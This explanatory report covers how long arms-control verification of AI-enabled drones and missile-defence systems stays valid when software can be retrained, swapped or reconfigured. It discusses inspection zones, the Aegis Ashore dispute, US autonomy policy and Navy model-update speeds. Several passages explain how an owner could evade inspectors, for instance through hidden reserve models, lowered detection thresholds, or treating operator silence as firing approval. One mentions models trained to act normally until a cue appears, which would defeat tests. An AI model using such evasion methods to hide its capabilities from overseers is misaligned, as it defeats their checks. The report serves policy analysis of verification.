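# How long verification of AI-enabled military forces stays valid when their software can be retrained or replaced

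## What an inspection of AI-enabled forces shows, and why it can expire

In arms control verification, one state checks whether another is keeping an agreement about weapons. Inspectors visit bases, satellites photograph missile sites, governments exchange lists of what they own, and analysts use this evidence to judge whether the other side is complying. States have checked missiles, tanks and chemical weapons this way for decades, but no treaty in force does the same for weapons whose behaviour depends on artificial intelligence (AI). The owner of a drone, a missile defence or a command system can change what it is able to do by changing its software, without altering anything an inspector could photograph. An accurate inspection report may therefore be out of date within a month, or even a day, of the inspectors signing it.

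This report uses "verification" in the arms control sense, in which one government gathers evidence about another government's forces, usually despite some resistance. Computer scientists also use the word for showing that a program behaves as intended.

### What verification is for

A state that secretly keeps forbidden weapons could attack a partner that gave them up. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), the physicist Jürgen Altmann argues that fear of this gives even honest governments a reason to hide a few weapons of their own. Reliable checks remove that reason, and they also help a treaty through a legislature. Verifiability was much disputed when the US Senate debated the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which it rejected in 1999. Altmann adds that governments have sometimes used a supposed lack of verifiability as a pretext to avoid opposing a treaty openly. An official's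 claim that nobody can verify AI may be a pretext too.

Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, assumes that a state with enough will and money can find some way to cheat, so he does not aim for perfect detection. He uses a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense. Verification is effective by this standard if, whenever the other side breaks the limits "in any militarily significant way", the inspecting side finds out early enough to respond and deny the cheater the benefit.

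The standard allows for small violations but is much stricter about detecting violations in time to respond. Suppose a state needs six months to respond to a violation, say by building more missiles or hiding the ones it has, and its inspectors would notice cheating within two months. The standard is then met only for violations that take at least eight months to give the violator an advantage. Secretly building several hundred missiles may well take that long, but loading a new file onto several hundred drones may not.

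Mittelsteadt also says verification can have the more modest aim of leaving a would-be cheater unsure of getting away with it. A check that fails Nitze's test can still create that doubt.

### A tank, a missile and a drone

Tanks are easy to inspect. Governments provide photographs of each type of major weapon under the Vienna Document, a European military transparency agreement that is still valid, and did so under the now-defunct Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. For battle tanks, they also give the main gun's calibre and the unladen weight. An inspector can take this information to a base and count the tanks. The gun and armour that make a tank dangerous also make it recognisable, and a state that wants more tanks needs a factory.

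Missiles can be harder to inspect. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a problem that arose under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. By their account, the treaty banned the Soviet-designed SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside and carried a different warhead. Experts told the two apart with a detector that measured the neutrons each gave off. Experts on either side could check this physical measurement against an objective standard.

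With an armed drone there may be nothing comparable to measure. Around 40 countries had armed drones when Altmann wrote in 2024, and in most of them a human operator watches the video and decides what to attack. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has activated it, and that the term describes what a weapon does, whatever it looks like. The same airframe can serve in both roles. According to Altmann, the only difference is whether the control software waits for a human command.

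He would have preferred a ban on all armed drones, because inspectors could check compliance from outside the aircraft by looking for bomb bays, guns, and the mounting points under wings and fuselage that carry weapons. But too many countries already own armed drones for a ban to be realistic. Diplomats now want to draw the line between human and machine control of an attack. That difference lies in the software, so inspectors can't detect it by looking for those features.

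### How one drone can change

In a hypothetical example, a state declares 300 strike drones. Each carries a camera and a small computer running a model that picks out military vehicles and draws a box around them on the operator's screen. The operator must approve every strike. Inspectors arrive on 1 March, test a sample and confirm all this. They have confirmed the fleet's *verified state*, which is its configuration and capability at a stated time. Their record is the *baseline* for any later comparison.

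The model's ability to spot vehicles comes largely from its *weights*, which are numbers set during training and stored in a file on the drone's computer. Engineers can change those numbers by training the model on new data, which is called *retraining*. Often they don't need to start from scratch and can train the existing model a little further, for example on new pictures of missile launchers under camouflage nets. This is called *fine-tuning*. A drone that used to find trucks might then find the launchers that the other side relies on for retaliation.

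In a *model swap*, engineers replace the installed model with another that already exists, perhaps one they finished last year and kept in a laboratory. This requires no new training. They can also change the conventional code around the model. A short piece of that code may determine whether the drone waits for the operator before it fires, so the most legally important change could be one of the smallest changes to the software.

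Each of these changes still has to reach the drones. Someone must build the new version, approve it, sign it (attach a cryptographic mark that shows it is genuine), deliver it and install it. These steps make up the *update channel*, which may end in a radio link or a technician with a cable. Routine bug fixes go through the same channel, so an observer learns very little from knowing only that an update went out.

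If the state sends a new model through the channel on the evening of 1 March, the fleet will look exactly the same on 2 March as it did when the inspectors counted it.

### What inspectors could learn on the day

Mittelsteadt writes that people usually assume an inspector needs access to all of a drone's software, since any unread part could hide a program that controls the weapon. No military would agree to that, and the inspector couldn't understand much of what a machine-learning system contains anyway.

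His workaround is to divide the machine into verification zones, which the parties open to inspection, and quarantine zones, which stay closed and which inspectors assume by default contain AI. To check that a human controls a drone's use of force, inspectors would open the subsystem that releases the weapon, leave others such as fuel management closed, and trace where the release commands come from. The drone fails if commands can come from a closed zone, because an AI might have issued them. It passes if commands can come only from an open zone that contains no AI, and lead back to a human. A small piece of gatekeeping software between the zones could let a navigation AI pass along target coordinates while blocking any instruction to fire.

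This sensibly limits what inspectors must examine, though Mittelsteadt concedes that many existing weapons would not divide so neatly and that opening any part of them carries a cybersecurity risk. It also checks only for human control. In the imaginary fleet, the vehicle-spotting model could sit in a closed zone, and an inspector who traced only the firing commands would not notice that it had learned to find missile launchers. The drone would pass the inspection even though its military value had changed a great deal.

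Mittelsteadt also suggests looking for the specialised chips that run AI quickly. Replacing chips across a fleet takes physical work, so a finding about hardware should stay valid longer than one about software. But he admits that small drones may manage with ordinary processors. And a drone with a permitted AI model on board already carries whatever chip the forbidden model would need.

### Why the finding expires

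Altmann and Mittelsteadt state the problem in almost the same terms. Altmann writes that inspectors could in principle read the control software, but that armed forces would find this far too intrusive. Even if a state allowed it and the inspectors found no autonomous attack mode, a modified version with one could be installed on the weapon soon afterwards. He concludes that confirming in advance that a drone cannot attack autonomously is "virtually impossible".

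Mittelsteadt had reached the same conclusion three years earlier, though he started out more hopeful. After describing his zones and chip checks, he writes that "inspections only offer certainty in the very short term", because the owner could alter a compliant system right after the visit.

Both arguments are based on how software works. Neither author measured how long a real force takes to change, though both arguments depend a good deal on the change happening "soon" or "immediately". The argument is strongest for a single drone and a rule about human control, where the forbidden version of the software may differ very little from the permitted one and could be ready before inspectors arrive. It is weaker for a whole fleet, or for a capability that needs new data, training and trials before a commander would trust it. Changing a force takes more than copying a file. How much more is an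 empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a quadcopter and a missile-defence network.

Mittelsteadt and Altmann also propose different remedies. Mittelsteadt wants to keep the original finding valid for longer, using digital fingerprints of the inspected code and sensors that detect when a machine starts running something else. Altmann gives up on advance assurance and would have states keep secure records of each attack, so that inspectors can check afterwards whether a human was in charge.

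### The charge that AI is unverifiable

The most pessimistic official judgement came from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president until 2021. Altmann quotes the commission as saying that "arms control of AI-enabled weapon systems is currently technically unverifiable". The word "currently" matters because the commission also proposed that the United States pursue technical means of verifying future agreements.

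In his 2024 article, Altmann in effect accepts the commission's point about inspections before an attack but rejects it for checks afterward. He thinks such checks would add little burden because armed forces already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks. He acknowledges that his scheme still has to be developed and tested, and it covers only whether a human controlled an attack.

Fujimoto and Benz, researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, are closer to the commission. Writing in 2026, they observe that successful past checks relied on physical measurements, like the neutron count that separated the two missiles, and that AI has no equivalent. Researchers are trying to work out what the numbers inside a model do, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Fujimoto and Benz mainly refer to nuclear arms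 control, but in weighing objections to their own case they turn to the Biological Weapons Convention, which still lacks a formal verification regime after decades of negotiation. Biology has many private players, widely spread skills, and equipment that serves both peaceful and military ends. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to verify, because it shares these features and its products are intangible and change quickly.

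This position paper reports no experiments of its own, and it treats two separate problems as one. Inspectors may not understand what a model will do even when they have it in front of them, and the model may be replaced by the following week. Progress on the first problem would not solve the second, because inspectors who understood the weights perfectly on 1 March still couldn't tell whether the same weights were in use on 2 March. Inspectors could also prove that a file has not changed without knowing how the drone will behave in fog.

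Fujimoto and Benz suggest one measurable quantity, the computing power that a state uses for military AI. They suspect that it tracks danger more closely in military uses than elsewhere, and they call for research to find out. Even if they are right, a cap on computing power would mainly limit large training runs. Fine-tuning needs much less computing power, and swapping models needs no training, so the quickest ways to change a force's software after verification would probably stay below the cap.

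### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz see its end as a sign that the major powers are reluctant to open their forces to one another, and they concede that it may be too early for AI arms control. They point to confidence-building measures as another tool. These measures reduce risk through openness without setting limits.

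The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. An expert group finished three years of work under the convention on 5 September 2026. Its report affirmed the need for human control, but Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final text dropped references to design, development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These omissions are unfortunate for software inspection, because a duty to keep weapons traceable could naturally have included a duty to record what software they run.

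The convention's review conference followed in November and ended before dawn on Saturday the 21st. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules on a short timetable, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports. All 128 parties must agree, so the opponents could block the rules. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes from a pro-treaty standpoint how the text changed on the last night. At about 2 a.m. the draft still required states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 Russia had got both phrases removed, and the text was now a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years.

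It is not yet clear whether that instrument will be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty was not closed. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Even a strong text would concern weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. It would presumably not cover command software that only advises a general, or a surveillance drone that gets better at finding submarines.

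A government that wants to check a rival's AI-enabled forces must therefore design most of the verification process itself. It must work out how often its inspectors would need to return, given how quickly the rival can retrain or replace its models. It must also establish whether it could monitor updates as they go out, so that inspectors don't have to start over at every visit, and whether any verified state lasts long enough for a military planner to rely on it.

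## Deciding which changes to a system count

Before anyone can work out how often inspectors should return, the two sides must agree on which changes would make the last finding wrong. Engineers working on the imaginary fleet of 300 strike drones might correct a label on the operator's screen, retrain the vehicle-spotting model on pictures of missile launchers, or delete the few lines of code that make a drone wait for its operator. Inspectors who only compared files with the baseline would see all three edits as differences. The label correction wouldn't matter to the rival, but either of the other edits could be a *militarily significant change*, meaning one that alters what the rival must do to defend itself or to retaliate.

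This phrase makes a poor treaty rule by itself. It depends on the rival's plans, which the drones' owner doesn't know, and on the drones' abilities, which the rival can't see. Negotiators would need a rule both sides can apply, such as a list of parts and settings for inspectors to record, with a stated amount of change beyond which the owner must report.

### From the airframe down to the settings

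Some parts of a force are much easier to put on such a list than others. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) point to size, weight, endurance, payload and warhead as features that outsiders can observe and owners find hard to change. An autonomous vehicle's sensors may also be visible.

A strike drone has several layers between its airframe and its settings, including sensors, data links, control software and the model's weights. Adding a thermal camera would let the fleet work at night, although a model trained on daylight pictures would probably need retraining first. A new data link could let one drone pass a target to another. Many systems also have a target library, which lists the vehicle types or radar signatures the system should recognise. Engineers can often add an entry to the library without changing the model.

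The quickest changes are to the settings around the model. On a drone, these include the area where it may attack and how confident the model must be before it draws a box around an object. Command software may use a language model, which receives written instructions called a prompt and can use other programs, called tools, for tasks such as searching satellite images. An officer could rewrite the prompt or connect a new tool in an afternoon.

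The times in the table are rough estimates for a capable military that has decided on a change but has not yet prepared it.

| Layer | Example in the drone fleet | Rough time to change | Visible from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms and munitions | Airframe, weapon mounts, warhead | Months for a refit, years for a new design | Mostly |
| Sensors and processors | Camera, onboard computer | Months | Sensors often, processors only with the case open |
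| Communications | Radio, antenna, data link | Weeks to months for equipment, hours for settings | Antennas and some transmissions |
| Control software | Code that waits for the operator | Days to months | No |
| Model weights | File that determines which vehicles the model can spot | Days to months | No |
| Target library | List of vehicle types | Hours to weeks | No |
| Prompts, tools and engagement settings | Confidence level, permitted area | Minutes to days | No |

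The order has exceptions. Collecting pictures of a rival's hidden launchers may take longer than bolting on an antenna. Preparing in advance also shortens every change in the lower rows, since a technician can install a finished model in minutes. In general, though, the layers outsiders can see take longer to change than the ones they can't.

Military importance does not follow the same order. New software alone can make an armed drone autonomous, so a buyer could convert legally exported drones after delivery, as FlightGlobal noted in an article on regulating such weapons. A treaty that covered only changes made by the manufacturer would miss such conversions.

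States can also move a function from a fast layer to a slow one. Lamberth and Scharre suggest putting code that should never change into read-only memory or into a chip built for one task. If the instruction to wait for the operator were in such a chip, removing it would require opening 300 drones. Inspectors would still have to confirm that no other circuit could fire the weapon. This approach suits a short, stable piece of logic much better than a vision model the owner wants to keep improving.

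Negotiators also have to decide what counts as part of the system. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This makes military sense, because a better targeting program on a server hundreds of kilometres away could transform a drone fleet without changing a file on any drone. But inspectors would then need access to the server, and perhaps to the intelligence that feeds it, and few governments would agree to that.

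### The launchers in Romania and Poland

The United States and Russia argued for years over a missile launcher whose legality depended partly on software it lacked. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres but not sea-based ones, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains. US warships carry the Mk 41, a set of vertical launch tubes that can fire either defensive interceptors or Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States planned to put the same type of launcher on land in Romania and Poland as part of the Aegis Ashore missile defence system.

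Russia objected that this would put a cruise missile launcher on land. In 2014 the Arms Control Association wrote that it was unclear whether the United States would modify the land version so that it could not fire cruise missiles.

US officials answered that the resemblance was misleading. The Atlantic Council's *Top Pentagon Official Disputes Russian Claims that Aegis Ashore Violates INF Treaty* reports that Brian McKeon of the Pentagon conceded the system "may look a lot like the system on a cruiser" but said it lacked essential elements for firing a land-attack missile and had never been tested for that purpose. The State Department made the same case in December 2017, naming software as one of several barriers. It said the system lacked "the software, fire control hardware, support equipment, and other infrastructure" for launching a Tomahawk, according to the text reproduced in DefenseMirror's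 *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty*.

Russia's public replies focused on the launcher. In April 2017 its Foreign Ministry described the Romanian system as similar to the Mk 41 and able to launch Tomahawks, and called this a grave violation, according to the Arms Control Association. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov told TASS, the Russian state news agency, in November 2018 that the launchers allowed the combat use of Tomahawks. *Is Russia Solely to Blame for Violations of the INF Treaty?*, published in The Nation, argues more plainly that someone could supply the missing parts, and calls the necessary modifications "relatively simple". In public, the governments argued mainly about whether the launchers could fire a Tomahawk, and hardly at all about how long it would take to convert them.

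The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019. On 18 August the Pentagon fired a variant of the Tomahawk from a Mk 41, as a spokesperson confirmed to Janes, a defence publisher. The test showed that this type of launcher could fire a cruise missile from land with the right supporting equipment, but not what the Romanian site would have needed or how long engineers had been preparing.

The launch also did not prove an earlier violation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Sunday's US Missile Launch, Explained* points out that a launcher violated the treaty only if it had launched a prohibited missile from the ground, and no Mk 41 had done so while the treaty was in force. This rule is simple because it relies on an event that others can observe. It would work badly for an autonomous mode that engineers can test in simulation, because the first event a rival could observe might be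 an attack.

Washington later said it was willing to discuss a physical check that would let Russia confirm there were no Tomahawks at the two sites. It made the offer in a written reply to Moscow in January 2022, which the Spanish newspaper El País published, and wanted similar access to two Russian missile bases in return. Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks later and nothing came of the offer. Inspecting for missiles was sensible because a site without them stays harmless until someone delivers some, whereas finding that a program was missing would have reassured Russia only until someone loaded it.

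A barrier made only of software would have been much weaker than the one the United States described. Inspectors can check whether fire control hardware is absent, and installing it takes people and equipment. The drones in the hypothetical fleet already have weapon mounts, cameras and a suitable processor, so their owner could not offer that kind of assurance.

### Better performance from the same weights

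Counting only changes to the weights might make a regime simpler, but a drone could become better at its job without any such change. Inspectors could record the *hash* of the weights file, a short digital fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. A matching hash later would show only that the file was the same.

Engineers can change what a system shows its operator without changing the model's weights file. Suppose the model gives every object a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the operator's screen shows only objects that score above 0.8. A camouflaged launcher that scores 0.6 stays hidden. If an engineer lowers the cut-off to 0.5, the launcher appears, along with more false alarms. Engineers could then remove many of the false alarms by comparing results from several drones and keeping only the objects that most of them found. They could also cut each picture into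 tiles and run the model on each one, so that distant vehicles take up more of the image.

Language models gain from similar additions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques that developers apply after the main training, including better prompts, access to tools, and programs that generate several answers and select the best. The researchers expressed each improvement as the amount of extra training computation that would have produced the same gain. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some more than twentyfold.

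These figures come from published benchmark results for models of that period, so the multiples can't be applied to a targeting system in 2026. Some of the techniques also involve a little fine-tuning, which would change the hash. Even so, the review gives a good reason not to treat unchanged weights as a limit on capability. It also weakens the proposal by Fujimoto and Benz to measure a state's computing power, because a state can get some of the benefit of a larger training run without doing one.

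Inspectors could instead test performance directly, by showing the model a set of pictures and recording how many launchers it finds. But the inspecting state would have to supply realistic pictures of its own camouflaged launchers, which could teach the rival what to look for. Developers can also train a model to behave normally until a particular cue appears, and a test without that cue would miss the change in behaviour.

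The baseline has to describe the whole configuration, including the sensors, the target library and the settings around the model, because a check on the weights alone would miss changes to them. But this greatly increases the number of changes that someone must judge.

### When states re-examine their own weapons

Armed forces already have to decide which changes to their own weapons require new tests or a new legal opinion. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is an unusually detailed public example of rules for these decisions. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one, so the January 2023 text still seems to apply.

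Under that text, senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs new approval if it differs so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The differences that matter are changes to its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets, or expected adversary countermeasures. A treaty could use these categories as a checklist. They focus on what a weapon is for, so a change of target set counts whether engineers made it in the weights or in a library.

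The testing rules in the U.S. Department of Defense directive distinguish more finely between changes. After a weapon's initial operational tests, testers check further changes to make sure critical safety features still work. They also look for new operating states, meaning conditions the system can be in. Each new or revised state gets additional tests. A change to the *state transition matrix*, which describes how the system can move between states, may require new operational tests of the whole system.

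Suppose a drone has four states: searching, tracking, waiting for approval and firing. A matrix with a row and a column for each state can show which moves between them are possible. Each possible move is marked 1 and each impossible one 0. When the drone is inspected, the entry for moving from tracking to firing is 0, and the drone can start firing only from the waiting state. An update that changes this 0 to a 1 lets the drone fire without approval, even if it alters very little code. A treaty on human control could require parties to report that change but not thousands of harmless edits.

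A determined cheater could get around this rule by having the drone treat two seconds of silence from the operator as approval. The grid would look the same because the drone would still pass through waiting before it fired. To prevent this, the rule would need to include the conditions for each move as well as the moves themselves. The rule also would not cover a model that has become better at finding launchers, since the drone would search, track and wait as before.

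The senior review would probably miss that improvement too. The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator selects the individual targets or specific groups of targets, even when software finds, identifies and ranks the candidates. Weapons that are only semi-autonomous do not need senior review. The imaginary fleet could therefore learn to find a rival's nuclear launchers and still count as semi-autonomous, though the testing rules would still apply.

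The directive does not cover unarmed platforms or cyber capabilities. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper by Vignard from the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that the drafters of the original directive left out cyber because including it would have delayed an urgent policy. A treaty that copied the directive's scope would also exclude cyber capabilities, along with the unarmed reconnaissance drones that might find the launchers.

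These gaps are reasonable in a domestic policy, which the U.S. Department of Defense uses to prevent its weapons from attacking targets their operators did not intend. A model that recognises launchers more reliably will make fewer such mistakes, so a safety reviewer should welcome the change that most alarms a rival. The directive also requires tests to confirm that AI-enabled weapons "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Rapid reprogramming helps engineers correct dangerous behaviour, but it can also quickly make a foreign inspector's findings out of date.

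Legal reviews have a similar limitation. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The article does not define how much an existing weapon must change before it counts as new, so each government decides for itself. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but the directive requires legal reviews of modifications as well as purchases. In both cases, lawyers ask whether the weapon can be used lawfully. Missile launchers are normally lawful targets in war, so a drone that has become much better at destroying them could pass easily.

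Even a well-written threshold works only if someone notices the change. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, and three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that some of the projects were at an early stage. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common the problem is, but a treaty partner could not assume that even the owner has a complete record of changes.

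American policy is also moving towards fewer repeat reviews, at least for weapons that shoot down drones. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo that bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* also reports a ten-day target for legal reviews once the reviewers have the necessary information. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had written to him in June that he was concerned a rapid revision of the autonomy directive might compress testing.

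Words such as "material" and "substantially" can work inside one department, where a superior can settle disputes. In a treaty, the system's owner would have an interest in calling every change minor, and its rival in calling it major. Past decisions might narrow the disagreement if both sides could read them, but DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* observes that even "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely confuse related terms.

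The directive also lets senior officials ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review in cases of urgent military need. This exception is understandable in a national policy, but in a treaty it would allow unreviewed changes during a crisis, when the other side would most want to know about them.

### Too many alarms or too few

Suppose the drones' owner updates the control software twice a month and changes the target library or settings once a week. That makes 76 changes a year, or 380 over five years. Suppose also that two of them are militarily significant. If the treaty counts every change, inspectors receive 190 alerts for each significant one. They must either investigate every alert, at great expense, or get used to dismissing them and risk missing the two that matter.

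A broad rule would also tend to produce false alarms during crises, when they could frighten other states most. Armies have good reasons to fix faults and load new target data when they expect to fight. Lamberth and Scharre warn that an update to improve a system on the eve of a conflict could trigger an alert and lead other states to assume a violation.

A narrow rule avoids most of this, but it shows a would-be cheater which changes won't be checked. If the treaty counts only new weights and changes to the firing code, the owner can still add launchers to the target library or lower the confidence cut-off. The owner could also design the next generation of drones so that more of their behaviour depends on layers the treaty doesn't cover. Such a regime might run for years without an alarm while the fleet became a serious threat to the rival's missiles.

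The better compromise is probably for the owner to log every change, with only certain kinds leading to questions or a visit. These might include any new way for the drone to reach the firing state, any new class of target, and any link that lets another system choose targets for the fleet. Inspectors could check a random sample of the remaining entries to discourage the owner from mislabelling them. This would reduce the number of alarms while keeping a full record, although gradual improvements in performance would still be hard to classify. Ten small updates might together have the effect of one large one, so each new version should always be compared with the original baseline, not just the previous version.

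The list of reportable changes would need regular revision. The White House memorandum calls for a review of the US directive every year, and CSIS notes that this is the first time the policy has had a fixed revision cycle. A treaty list would go out of date just as quickly if amending it required a new round of negotiations. The parties could let a joint technical commission revise it, but each government would then give its rival's experts a say in what inspectors may ask to see.

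## Estimating how fast a force can be changed

Once two governments agree on which changes matter, the inspecting side needs to know how quickly the owner could make one. Nuclear inspectors use *conversion time*, the time a country would need to turn the material it holds into parts for a bomb. For an AI-enabled force, conversion time is how long the owner would need to change the force significantly from its verified state. Annual inspections offer little protection against a change that takes two days.

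Most published figures for update speed come from armed forces and companies that want to look fast, and the figures measure different things. A claim to have cut update times "from months to days" may refer to training a model, getting it approved, or just sending a file to a drone.

### Creating, approving and installing a model

*Creation time* runs from the decision to build a new model until engineers have a file that works in the laboratory. It includes collecting and labelling data as well as training. *Approval time* covers tests, security checks, any legal review and the signature of whoever is responsible. *Installation time* runs from the order to install an approved file until enough of the fleet is using it.

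Suppose the owner of the 300 imaginary strike drones wants a model that finds camouflaged missile launchers. Creating it takes eight weeks, approving it takes four, and installing it takes three days. If the engineers start on the day the inspectors leave, the fleet will change 87 days later. But they may have started earlier. With C, A and I for the creation, approval and installation times, and H for the head start they had on creation and approval when the inspectors left, the conversion time is:

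T = max(0, C + A − H) + I

A head start of six weeks cuts the 87 days to 45. A head start of twelve weeks cuts them to three, because the approved model is already sitting on a laboratory server and the owner only has to swap it in. (The formula assumes that the steps follow one another. Engineers can test while they train, so the true figure may be lower.)

The inspecting state can't see H, because its inspectors looked at drones, and a drone holds no trace of a model that hasn't been loaded onto it. Intelligence agencies might notice a data-collection effort or unusual flight trials, but noticing nothing is weak evidence that no reserve model exists. A planner worried about a sudden change should therefore assume that a reserve model is already finished and count only the time needed to install it.

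Reserve models go out of date. If the rival repaints its launchers or buys new decoys, a model trained on last year's pictures may not recognize them, and the owner will have to collect new data. The rival can therefore lengthen its opponent's creation time to some extent. It can't do this when the limit is a rule about human control, because a version of the software that fires without waiting for the operator will still do so in five years, whatever the launchers look like.

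### Mine-hunting drones

The fullest public account of fast updating comes from mine hunting. The US Navy uses underwater drones to scan the seabed with sonar, and an onboard recognition model picks out shapes that may be mines. Sailors used to go through the footage themselves to tell explosives from fish traps, and they still review the images the drones send.

A mine-recognition model that works over sand may fail over rock or debris. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, pointed out that the bottom of the Red Sea looks different from the bottom off Hawaii. Opponents also change their mines. Updating a model to handle such differences used to take about six months.

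In 2022 the Navy and DIU set out to shorten this with Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations). They chose five companies to supply the tools around the recognition models. Developers such as Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory build the models, according to ExecutiveBiz. DIU's *Arize Ai — AMMO*, a catalogue entry for one of the five companies, lists the steps the Pentagon wanted to link: monitoring the deployed model's performance, retrieving data from the vehicle, retraining the model, compiling it for the particular hardware, validating it and redeploying it.

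The Navy tried the whole update cycle in the autumn of 2023 at an exercise called an Integrated Battle Problem. According to Commander Eli Ford, a programme manager, participants collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and returned updated versions to operators. ExecutiveBiz reports that the tools cut the update time at that exercise by 97 percent. Verdict (2024) reports that each company had deployed its part of the pipeline by April 2024, and Bloomberg wrote in 2024 that the drones were in the Indo-Pacific and had joined exercises there.

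Sources disagree on how long an update now takes. DIU's announcement, as reported by Verdict, said "a few days". Major Nick Ksiazek, the Marine who led the project at DIU, put it at less than a week. Domino Data Lab (2024), one of the five contractors, claimed two weeks to deploy a model, down from six months, and two weeks to retrain one, down from twelve. Domino's later case study, *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*, gives six days for each. Latent AI, another contractor, advertises both an 18-fold reduction and a 97 percent reduction on the same page. Starting from six months, the first would leave ten days and the second between five and six.

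Some of this may be real improvement, and some may come from counting different steps. Domino doesn't make clear whether its six days of retraining and six days of deployment overlap. If they don't, the full cycle takes twelve days. All the figures come from the office that ran the project or from companies that sell the tools. They all show the time falling from months to no more than a few weeks, so that finding seems solid, but the six-day figure should still be attributed to Domino.

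Faster training probably explains only part of the gain. According to Domino Data Lab's *Mean time to effect* (2026), the Navy used to tie software updates to the hardware's maintenance schedule. Crews had to take a drone out of the sea to update it, but they can now send it the new model remotely when it surfaces. Much of the old six months must have been spent waiting.

Estimates of conversion time can go out of date, just as inspection findings can, which makes it harder to set an inspection schedule. The companies got their prototype agreements in the autumn of 2022, and the exercise took place in the autumn of 2023. In about a year, the time needed to update these drones fell by more than 90%, largely through changes to software tools and procedures that a visitor to the pier would have had no reason to notice.

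The Navy has kept paying for this speed. The first contracts with the five companies had a ceiling of $7.5 million. In 2025, Domino won $16.5 million for work that would extend beyond mines, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). In late April 2026, during a shaky ceasefire between the United States and Iran and with Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz, it won a contract worth up to $99.7 million. Stone's *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (Reuters, 2026) reports the award and quotes the company's chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, as saying that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in a week, a change that would once have taken a year.

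Robinson was describing a hypothetical transfer, and a Navy spokesman had no immediate comment. The contract is good evidence that the Navy values fast retraining, but it doesn't show that anyone has done it in the strait.

### Missile defence and command networks

Aegis is the US Navy's system for tracking and shooting down aircraft and missiles, and the launchers in Romania and Poland belong to its land version. Changing its software has long been slow, because a fault during an attack could lead to the loss of a ship. According to Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More* (2026), an improvement that once took months now takes "just days or even hours".

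In Lockheed's account, the crew's mission data goes to a company centre ashore, where specialists analyse it and produce new weights files that help the radar tell real threats from other tracks. The rest of the software stays on its certified baseline, so nobody has to repeat the full certification, and automated tests check the new weights. The analysis alone used to take weeks by hand and now takes hours.

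Lockheed is selling the product and names no ship, exercise or date at which a crew received such an update, so its claim should count as a vendor's promise until the Navy or someone else confirms it. If Aegis works as Lockheed describes, its ability to recognise threats can improve while the certified software stays the same, and a foreign inspector who compared only the main software version could miss the change. Lockheed is also developing a kit to do the processing on the ship, which it expects to bring the learning close to real time. Creating and installing a model would then both happen on board, with no file arriving from shore.

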